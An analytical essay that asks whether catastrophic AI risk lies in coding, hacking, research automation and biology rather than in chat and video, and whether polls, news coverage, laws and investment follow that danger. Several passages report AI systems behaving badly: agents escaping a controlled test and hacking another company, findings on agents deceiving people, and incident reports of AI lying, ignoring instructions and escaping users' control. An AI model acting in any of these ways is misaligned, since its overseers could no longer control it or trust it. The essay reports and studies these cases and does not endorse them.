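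Each of these harms can devastate its victims, and together they justify laws and police work. But none comes close to mass death or a permanent loss of freedom, however often it happens, unless it leads to something larger.

The larger harm usually suggested is a war started by a fake. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video of President Zelensky on a Ukrainian television station's website, in which he told his soldiers to lay down their arms. He posted a real video denying it the same day, and the soldiers fought on. Governments can check a video against other sources, such as satellites and their own diplomats. Leaders have also faked pretexts for war without AI. In 1939 the SS staged a Polish attack on a German radio station the night before Germany invaded Poland.

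Removing AI-made images and video would reduce the risk of catastrophe very little. A stronger argument for their danger is that they help with other attacks, as when a criminal imitates a manager's voice to get an employee's password. Some break-ins would be harder without these tools, but attackers already get passwords with ordinary emails.

### Do video models lead to robots?

A video model might matter more for what it learns than for the clips it makes. To generate a convincing film of a falling cup, it must predict roughly how cups fall. OpenAI made this argument in *Video generation models as world simulators*, a report released when it introduced its video generator Sora in February 2024. In August 2025 Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can move around in, and tested one of its AI agents inside them.

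This could help robotics because robots learn slowly in the real world, where each attempt takes time and a mistake may break something. They could make far more attempts in simulation. Capable robots could contribute to catastrophe by replacing soldiers who might refuse an order, or by giving an escaped AI system a way to act without human help. They could also provide the hands-on skill that the novices in Active Site's trial lacked.

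Several of these steps are still forecasts, and video models are not the only way to take them. Engineers already train robots in conventional physics simulators and with recordings of people doing the work. In biology, language models are automating work by writing instructions for laboratory equipment. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow an OpenAI model could carry out on its own. Robotics would probably advance somewhat more slowly without video models, so they may add some risk overall, but no evidence yet shows that they add much.

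### Many moderate harms

Under the test so far, a catastrophe is an event with a recognisable cause. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this leaves out a class of dangers. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. On what she calls the decisive view, it comes from a sudden event, typically the actions of a superintelligent AI. On the accumulative view, smaller harms gradually weaken economies, governments and trust until a shock that a stronger society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

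Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information turn on each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars that governments are too weak to stop.

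There is some evidence that doubt about what is real can do damage. In January 2019 President Ali Bongo of Gabon, who had been seriously ill, appeared in a New Year video that some critics took for a fake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup, which failed within hours. Later analyses of the video found no sign of manipulation. The soldiers had other grievances, so the video can't explain the coup by itself, but it could have contributed without being fake.

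One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how a local crisis can become global. The pandemic does show that a shock can spread, but economies and governments recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

The other objection is that so many interacting harms are too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as an advantage because it reflects how the world works and directs attention to early warning signs. Looking for those signs is a reasonable research plan, but until someone identifies them and the thresholds, governments can't use the theory to judge whether fake videos or lost jobs are bringing a collapse closer.

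In her account, the catastrophe starts with hacking, so under the counterfactual test, removing hacking would prevent it. But if society is already fragile, another shock, such as a drought or a bank failure, might do the same damage, so removing hacking might only delay the collapse. Removing fake videos alone might also achieve little, because unemployment and surveillance would still be weakening society. Together, these harms could account for a large share of the risk even if each one's share is small.

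Not all of these harms come from chat or video. Kasirzadeh's list of insecurity threats includes cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, and other versions of the accumulative view depend mostly on AI doing people's work. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) links this view to falling shared prosperity and impaired learning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Kasirzadeh's hypothesis in arguing that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI takes over the roles that made governments and companies depend on them. Agents would be the main cause of that loss.

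Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) challenge the claim about visibility more directly in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They think catastrophes such as pandemics and nuclear war are easy to notice because they are vivid, while the slow effects of everyday chat escape attention. Their example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that others can't be trusted. Each answer is kind and would look acceptable to a reviewer, but over many sessions the assistant may make other explanations harder for the person to consider.

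If Li and colleagues are right, a familiar capability can do hidden harm. They offer the example as something to investigate, not as evidence that such harm happens, and they don't claim that such harms are as severe as existential ones. Their argument is a good reason to study people who use chatbots for years, but it doesn't yet show that chat drives catastrophic risk.

### The same model behind different windows

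The danger in biology is hard to see for a different reason, which is that a model's refusals can hide what it knows. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only which questions it answers and who may use it. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%.

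OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 High in biology and says the model still refuses requests to make biological weapons. Only organisations that OpenAI approves can use it, and it isn't in ChatGPT's chat tab. Anthropic similarly offers one model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.1 and, with different safeguards, to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5.1.

A member of the public who asks Astra a difficult question about a virus may therefore get a refusal. Anyone can open the chat window, but only specialists can understand the biological knowledge behind it.

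Removing the knowledge from the model would lower the risk however people used it, but removing only the chat window would do little, because people could get the same knowledge through a coding tool or an agent. The second premise, that most catastrophic risk comes from capabilities other than chat, images and video, therefore holds for images and video on present evidence. It holds for chat only if chat means the conversation itself and not the knowledge the model provides. The premise's list of coding, cyberattack and AI research automation should also include biology.

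## Whether public and political attention follows the danger

The third premise is that attention and investment follow what is visible. The two are easier to test separately, starting with attention. If attention followed the danger, people, newsrooms and legislators would rank AI issues roughly by expected catastrophic harm, meaning the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its size. On the evidence so far, hacking, the agentic coding behind it, AI research automation and biological knowledge would be near the top, with persuasion lower and fake images and video lower still. This order is a judgement, so small departures from it mean little.

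Even a large gap between attention and danger need not be a mistake. A teenager whose classmates pass around a fake nude picture of her is suffering now, and a law against it could help her now. Someone who has lost a job to AI has good reason to think about jobs first. Voters can also leave rare dangers to specialists, as they do with nuclear reactors, as long as the legislators who give those specialists their powers and budgets don't overlook those dangers.

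### What people say they fear

Hacking was the most common fear in the October 2026 poll mentioned earlier, at 73%. According to the Pulse of NH, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, 54% that economic inequality would grow, and 33% that humanity would go extinct.

People who ranked extinction low could still think it the most important risk. The question asked how high each risk was, and most people probably took that to mean how likely. But a 5% chance of a disaster that kills everyone is a larger expected harm than the near-certain loss of many jobs.

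Poll answers also depend heavily on wording. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. When YouGov asked earlier that year about technology in general causing the end of the human race, 41% were concerned and 14% very concerned, far fewer than were worried about misinformation (84%) or privacy (83%).

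In all these polls, the pollster named the dangers, so a person who has never thought about AI hacking could still call it a high risk. When Pew asked for the first kind of AI that came to mind, hardly anyone named agents, so people can fear what agents might do and still rarely think about them.

AI experts are generally more hopeful than the public. In a 2024 Pew survey that The Next Web (2026) cites, 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among specific harms, the two groups disagreed most about job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of the experts. They were about equally worried that AI would give people inaccurate information.

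Experts' levels of concern don't match the potential for catastrophic harm very well either. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern various outcomes deserved. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. The median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 5%. Most AI researchers don't specialise in risk, and coding agents barely worked in 2023, but it is hard to argue after this survey that only uninformed people worry about fake videos.

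### What newspapers cover

The broadest evidence on news coverage is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, a study of 27 countries by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). They collected English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise and categorise every harm the articles mentioned. They found harms in 16,312 articles, many of which mentioned several kinds.

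| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights | Privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Loss of control, extinction | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

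About one article in 14 mentioned an existential risk, while a quarter mentioned economic harms. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

The study probably undercounts attention to some of the most dangerous capabilities. GPT-4o's sorting scored just 0.60 out of 1 overall against human judgements, so Allaham and colleagues reported only the six of their 12 categories that it handled acceptably. They left out system and operational risks, where an attack on a computer network would most naturally belong. Help with biological weapons is in the same category as abuse images. Paywalls and dead links also kept them from downloading about three quarters of the articles they wanted.

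*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a six-country study by the same researchers, used different categories, and GPT-4o's agreement with people was much higher this time (0.90). Of the American articles that mentioned a harm, 37.3% covered socioeconomic or environmental harms, 31.1% covered malicious use, and 20.0% covered the safety and failures of AI systems.

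The malicious use category includes cyberattacks, disinformation and manipulation, and much of the coverage was about politics. Right-leaning outlets reported that the government might misuse AI to "make AI woke", and left-leaning ones that AI could spread far-right conspiracy theories. Only a very few articles in left-leaning outlets mentioned AI advising terrorists on biological weapons. The safety category is just as mixed, with right-leaning outlets writing about AI wiping out humanity and left-leaning ones about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break.

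A cautious tone is also a poor sign of attention to danger. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely than others to carry a cautionary moral. Most of this gap came from a general habit of negative reporting, and it shrank to 5.0 points after adjustment for each article's negativity. North American outlets were less often negative about AI (33.1% of articles) than about other subjects in a comparison set (40.8%).

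*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, reports that their coverage of AI emphasises everyday uses and current effects over speculation. This is sensible, because reporters can interview people who have already been harmed, such as victims of deepfake scams. But it means that a danger that is still mostly a forecast will get less coverage than its size would justify.

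Coverage of AI risk as a whole has grown quickly. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that it rose from 0.31% of Wall Street Journal articles in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Both content analyses by Allaham and colleagues end in October 2024, when AI systems were much worse at hacking than they are now, so newsrooms may have been right to say little about AI hacking then.

### What people rush to try

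Image and video launches have attracted users very quickly. OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025, and people used it to redraw family photos in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Six days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour, compared with five days to gain its first million after its 2022 launch. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said that 130 million people had made more than 700 million images in a little over a week.

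Google had a similar success that August with the image model known as Nano Banana. Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, said that it brought in more than 10 million new users in its first days. OpenAI's video app Sora reached a million downloads in under five days that autumn, although only people in North America with an invitation could use it.

Stronger reasoning drew far less interest. In August 2025 Altman said that before GPT-5 came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and only 7% of subscribers to its basic paid plan used a reasoning model on a given day. Free users had been able to try one since January by pressing a button. The shares rose to 7% and 24% within days of GPT-5's release, largely because ChatGPT now switched to a reasoning model automatically.

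One reasoning model did become widely popular. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later its chatbot was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The app showed its reasoning on the screen, and the news covered DeepSeek as a little-known Chinese company catching up with Silicon Valley. People had heard about R1 and could see it work, which wasn't true of o3 a month earlier.

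These numbers come from executives who wanted to publicise their products, and a rush of new users shows curiosity more than lasting use. In Pew Research Center's February survey (2026), about four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information and 38% of workers used them on the job, while a quarter or less used them to make images or video. People also don't choose apps by how much they add to catastrophic risk. The surges matter for attention because they determine which AI products journalists and legislators see their friends and children using.

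### What legislators pass

American states have passed far more laws about deepfakes than about the developers of the most capable AI models. By the end of 2025, 47 states had at least one law against deepfakes, according to the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 28 with laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. Only California and New York had passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable models.

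Congress has shown the same preference. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The House passed it 409 to 2. More than a year later, calls for federal action on AI safety from people as far apart as Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, had produced little, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

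However, counting laws exaggerates the mismatch. Deepfake laws fit easily into the criminal and election law that states already write, and no powerful industry defends fake pornography. Each state also needs its own deepfake law to protect its residents, whereas one state's law on frontier models can cover most of the important companies if they operate there. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so a second law like SB 53 in a small state would add much less than the first.

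Legislators paid attention to frontier models before they succeeded in regulating them. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against election deepfakes. Twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047, which the legislature had also passed and which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass casualties. Technology companies had lobbied heavily against it, so the different outcomes probably had more to do with opposition than with attention.

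### Why vivid harms come to mind

One well-tested explanation for why familiar harms get so much attention is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973. They asked people whether letters such as K appear more often first or third in English words. Most people chose first, because words that begin with K are easier to think of, but K is about twice as common in third place.

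People get many of their examples of danger from the news. In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared two American newspapers' reports of deaths with the actual causes. Disease killed about 100 times as many people as murder, but the papers carried about three times as many articles on murder as on disease. A fake video is like a murder story in that people remember it and can pass it on. Most people have nothing to remember about a model's ability to find a flaw in a hospital's software until somebody uses it.

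Slovic's later work complicates this explanation. He and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards on many qualities, and two groups of qualities explained most of the differences. One was dread, which includes a feeling of no control and the possibility of mass death. The other was unfamiliarity, meaning that a hazard is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. People saw hazards high in dread as riskier and wanted stricter rules for them. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings closely followed annual deaths, ranked it 20th.

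An AI system that escapes human control would be high in both dread and unfamiliarity, so Slovic's results predict that people will fear it greatly once somebody mentions it, even though no such system has killed anyone. Availability predicts that they will seldom think of it unprompted. Together these effects could explain why few people think of agents when they hear "AI" but many tell pollsters that they worry about human survival, though the polls can't show that this is the reason.

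Slovic also found that an accident can alarm people far more than its damage alone would if they take it as a sign of worse to come. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to much stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power. Lovely's warning shots would have to work the same way.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

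Some critics think that talk of catastrophe distracts from AI's other harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the existential-risk debate as speculation without evidence, and calls for governments to deal with job losses, bias and concentrated power instead. It argues partly that, after 60 years, nobody had observed recursive self-improvement or "strategic misalignment", in which an AI pursues its own goals by deceiving people. METR's findings on deception by agents have since weakened this argument, although nobody has shown that agents seek lasting power or that AI self-improvement sustains itself.

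Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim at the level of individuals, in three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks without lowering concern about current harms.

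The experiments used only a few headlines, so they can't show the effect of years of coverage, and they didn't test institutions. Newspapers have limited reporters and legislatures have limited days in session, so they may have to choose between risks even if each reader can worry about two at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

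The limited evidence on institutions doesn't show that talk of extinction has distracted them much from immediate harms so far. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses each premise of the distraction argument, including the claim that such talk leads politicians to legislate for the future instead of the present. It concludes that the argument is largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown. The state laws fit this conclusion, because most of the deepfake laws date from 2023 to 2025, when warnings about extinction became common.

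Polls don't support the idea that concern about fake videos and lost jobs keeps individuals from worrying about catastrophe, which the claim about visible capabilities depends on. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an Associated Press-NORC poll from October 2026 in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

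The two kinds of concern also overlap somewhat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse, an idea close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative view. A government that reduced disinformation to protect its next election might also be a little better at handling a pandemic. This is a reason to welcome attention to present harms, but that attention wouldn't make up for having nobody watching the capabilities that could cause the pandemic. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", asks why we shouldn't care about both.

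### After the summer of 2026

Hidden capabilities made headlines in 2026, whereas o3 had received little coverage. Over the summer OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and in September an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over fear that AI might wipe out humanity. The Straits Times reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, ending on 20 September, in which 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

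However, general opinion of AI barely moved. Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the summer, and Reuters/Ipsos asked its question in both August and September. The polls on the pace of AI are only roughly comparable because they come from different organisations, YouGov (2026) and AP-NORC.

| View of AI | Earlier in 2026 | September or October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March) | 53% |
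| Has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August) | 39% |
| Is developing too fast (YouGov, then AP-NORC) | 71% (May) | 64% |

The two comparable changes are small enough to be sampling error. Opinion had shifted much more before the break-ins became known. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the 55% in March was 11 points higher than in April 2025. In a Pew survey from late June, described in TechSpot's *Pew survey* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71% expected it to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024. The public was already unhappy with AI, for reasons people could see around them, when the news about agents came out.

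Hacking's place at the top of the October list suggests that the summer may have changed which dangers people worry about, but no earlier poll included the same question for comparison. People still worry more about humans using AI to harm humanity (52% in the September Quinnipiac poll) than about autonomous agents doing so (33%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in a poll that month. Since a capability such as hacking is dangerous in either case, the public can support safeguards against it without settling which is worse.

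Incident reports have shifted more clearly than opinion. AI Incident Database (2026), which catalogues harms from news reports, found that deepfake scams were still prominent in early 2026, but that incidents involving agents also formed a pronounced cluster. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government's AI Security Institute funds, counted more than 300 reports in July of AI systems escaping users' control, lying, ignoring instructions or acting harmfully. That was nearly twice the June figure, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The rise doesn't show how much more often agents misbehaved, because people were using more of them and may have been quicker to report problems.

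Public demand for AI rules is now far ahead of legislation. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% of respondents in March 2026 thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. At the time of the polls, Congress had done little in response.

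AI research automation is still unlikely to get this kind of attention. A company that suffers a break-in can report the damage, and journalists can describe what the agents did. If a developer's agents shorten the time to its next model by several months, there is no victim and no specific date to report. Any alarm would probably come from what the next model could do, and by then people would have lost months they might have used to prepare.

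## Whether investment follows the danger

The third premise covers investment as well as attention. Investors could follow the danger by paying companies to build the dangerous capabilities or by paying for protection against them, such as safety research, better security and independent testing. Because the first kind of spending tends to raise the risk and the second tends to lower it, it is hard to tell from total AI investment whether spending matches the danger.

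If investors did fund whatever the public sees, that would be partly good news, since money spent on generating videos can't also be spent on agents that can hack. But the two kinds of product share chips, staff and backers. A visible product attracted the money in 2022 and 2023, and much of that money later went into coding agents.

### ChatGPT and the spending race

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its model came from a series that had finished training early that year, and programmers could already pay to use similar models. OpenAI mainly added a free chat window and some training in how to hold a conversation.

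Rivals reacted within weeks. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December, the New York Times reported. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and in February it added an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the same week, and merged its two main AI research groups in April. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* credits ChatGPT with starting the boom, in which Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold during 2023.

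Anthropic's history suggests that the visible product mattered as well as the technology. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. The race began only after OpenAI released a comparable model to the public. Anthropic then benefited from the rush, and in the autumn of 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest up to a combined $6 billion in it.

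Chat therefore contributed to risk indirectly. Under the counterfactual test, its direct effect on the chance of a catastrophe in 2022 was close to zero, but its total effect includes every dangerous ability that the extra spending brought forward. The size of that effect is hard to estimate. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, and GPT-4 would probably have alarmed Google on its own a few months later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has also argued that extra spending early on may leave less room for growth later.

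### Who pays for AI now

By 2026 the fastest growth was in sales to businesses. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $6.7 billion in the second, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, said that consumers and businesses now each provide half of its revenue. Business revenue had doubled in a quarter and consumer revenue had grown by 20%, according to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. The table uses those growth rates to calculate business and consumer revenue in the second quarter, and the two figures add up to the $6.7 billion total.

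| OpenAI revenue | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $4.2 billion | $5.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Businesses | $2.5 billion | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Total | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | $3.3 billion |

Businesses thus accounted for about three quarters of the growth. Friar named coding and cybersecurity products among the causes, along with Dots, OpenAI's agents for companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* also mentions new models and aggressive price cuts. OpenAI divides its revenue by who pays, not by what they use, so the business half includes revenue from office workers who only chat. Consumer sales are growing too, and at 20% a quarter they would double in a year.

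Anthropic depends much more on businesses. Its revenue of about $17 billion in the same quarter exceeded OpenAI's, but Anthropic includes sales that cloud companies make for it, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partners' sales. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work. Customers who spend at least $100,000 a year provided 74% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピック11月19日にIPO 公開価格1株70〜78ドル、最大644億ドル調達へ*.

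Anthropic's pricing helps explain why agents earn so much. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A chatbot may answer a question with a few hundred tokens, but an agent uses tokens at every step of a task, and the customer pays for all of them. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes describes customers deploying more agents, which take more steps and use more tokens per task. By September 2026, customers Anthropic already had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much as they had then, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

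### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora reached a million downloads in under five days but lasted about seven months. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app, and its page *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now gives 26 April as the date it became unavailable. The company also gave up selling Sora to outside developers and dropped a plan to build video generation into ChatGPT.

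CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs. OpenAI did not say publicly which products would get Sora's chips. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, had recently told staff that the company was "orienting aggressively" towards productivity, especially for businesses. *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI could move the chips to coding and reasoning, which earn more. Anthropic's success with Claude Code made that choice more urgent.

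Sora was also struggling. Downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November 2025 to 1.1 million in February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why OpenAI is shutting down its viral AI video app Sora*, and film companies had objected to the use of their characters. A more popular app might have survived despite its computing costs. Disney had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license characters to Sora, but the deal fell through when OpenAI shut down the app.

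xAI and Google kept working on video, and The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* later reported that OpenAI meant to bring its video model back. The Sora researchers moved to simulating the physical world for robotics. Sora's closure is good evidence that OpenAI will drop a famous product when chips are scarce and business customers want them, but weak evidence that the whole industry has turned away from entertainment.

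### How developers divide their computing power

Revenue shows what customers want today. How a developer uses its computing power also shows what it is preparing, because the same chips can serve users or train the next model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users, based partly on projections that investors had seen in September 2024. In 2025 the split was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

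For Anthropic, the best source is its IPO prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used it to estimate how the company split its compute spending, including how much it might have spent on free Claude users.

| Developer and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
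| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.2 billion | At most $1.1 billion | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At least 66% |

OpenAI's research share fell as its number of users grew. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, but its research share still rose, partly because it had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted Claude. A developer with more chips than customers would also have a high research share, so the percentage doesn't measure how eager a company is to build dangerous capabilities. Dollar amounts are more informative, and Anthropic's spending on research, training and internal use rose about fivefold in a year.

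Besides coding and hacking, the research column includes image models, failed experiments, safety work and the agents that developers run for their own staff. Neither set of estimates separates these uses.

### Do chatbot users pay for research agents?

Consumers can help fund dangerous capabilities by paying for subscriptions. Their numbers also attract investors, who pay for data centres that are used to train coding and research agents as well. Published figures allow a rough comparison of these two sources of funding.

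An estimate for OpenAI's third quarter of 2026, with consumer revenue of $5 billion, requires three assumptions. The first is that serving users costs OpenAI two thirds of its revenue, as in late 2025, when Epoch AI estimated $4 billion of such costs against $6 billion of revenue. The second is that the company spends the $50 billion it has planned for computing in 2026 evenly over the year. The third is that half of this computing budget still goes to research and training, as in 2025.

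Consumers' payments then leave about $1.7 billion after the cost of serving them. Research and training use $6.25 billion of computing in the quarter, so consumers cover about 27% of that, before OpenAI pays its staff. If serving took only half of revenue, as Epoch AI thought plausible for 2024, consumers would cover 40%. But about 91% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and most of the cost of serving them should be counted against consumer revenue. If that cost used up all the consumer revenue, consumers would cover none of the research and training computing.

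OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the same quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its entire estimated spending on research computing. Investors are covering that loss, so ChatGPT's popularity probably helps fund research more by attracting investors than by bringing in subscription payments. Investors are paying partly for ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and the prospect of advertising to them, but nobody outside the negotiations knows how much of the company's $1.25 trillion valuation depends on those users.

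Anthropic can now pay for its research without a popular chatbot. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That left about $10.8 billion, well above the $5.9 billion it spent on computing for research, training and internal use. Most of the revenue came from businesses, and many of them were paying for coding ability, which the research then improves.

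### Would companies have built these agents anyway?

Someone could object that ChatGPT changed little, because companies would have pursued automation anyway, since it is worth far more than entertainment. Workers receive roughly half of the world's annual output of more than $100 trillion, while the entertainment and media industry takes in about $3 trillion. Even a small part of what workers receive would repay a great deal of investment.

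The early history shows that developers were going to build AI that writes software, with or without a famous chatbot. OpenAI's 2018 charter already described its goal as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft first invested in the company in 2019, putting in $1 billion. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began selling its coding assistant Copilot five months before ChatGPT appeared.

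ChatGPT may have led investors to fund AI developers sooner than they otherwise would have. In 2024 Anthropic had revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of almost $3 billion, nearly eight times its revenue, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Coding agents that could pay for themselves were still a year or more away, and until then the company depended on money from investors whom ChatGPT had excited. Without ChatGPT, investors might have waited for a coding product to prove itself, and developers would have had fewer chips to build one with.

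The objection is therefore weak over five years, though strong over 20. If ChatGPT brought capable coding agents forward by even a year, people lost a year to prepare, which is the same harm that research automation causes. The objection has become stronger by 2026 because business customers now pay for much of the research directly. Closing every image generator and consumer chatbot today would slow Anthropic much less than it would have slowed the industry in 2023.

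### Money for protection

Much less money goes to protection. The largest amounts that can be estimated are spent inside the AI developers. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in a single week in July 2026. Applying that share to at least $5.9 billion of computing for research, training and internal use in the first half of the year gives about $360 million, or $700 million at an annual rate. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures may not cover exactly the same computing.

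Outside the companies, the sums are smaller. The British government gives its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, about £66 million a year. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American equivalent in 2024. By rough estimates, philanthropists gave $100 million to AI safety work that year, more than half of it from Open Philanthropy.

| Spending | Rough annual amount |
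|---|---|
| OpenAI, all computing (2026 plan) | $50 billion |
| Anthropic, research, training and internal computing (first half of 2026, doubled) | $12 billion |
| Anthropic, safety computing (6% of the line above) | $0.7 billion |
| Philanthropy for AI safety (2024) | $0.1 billion |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | $0.09 billion |
| The American institute (2024) | Up to $0.01 billion |

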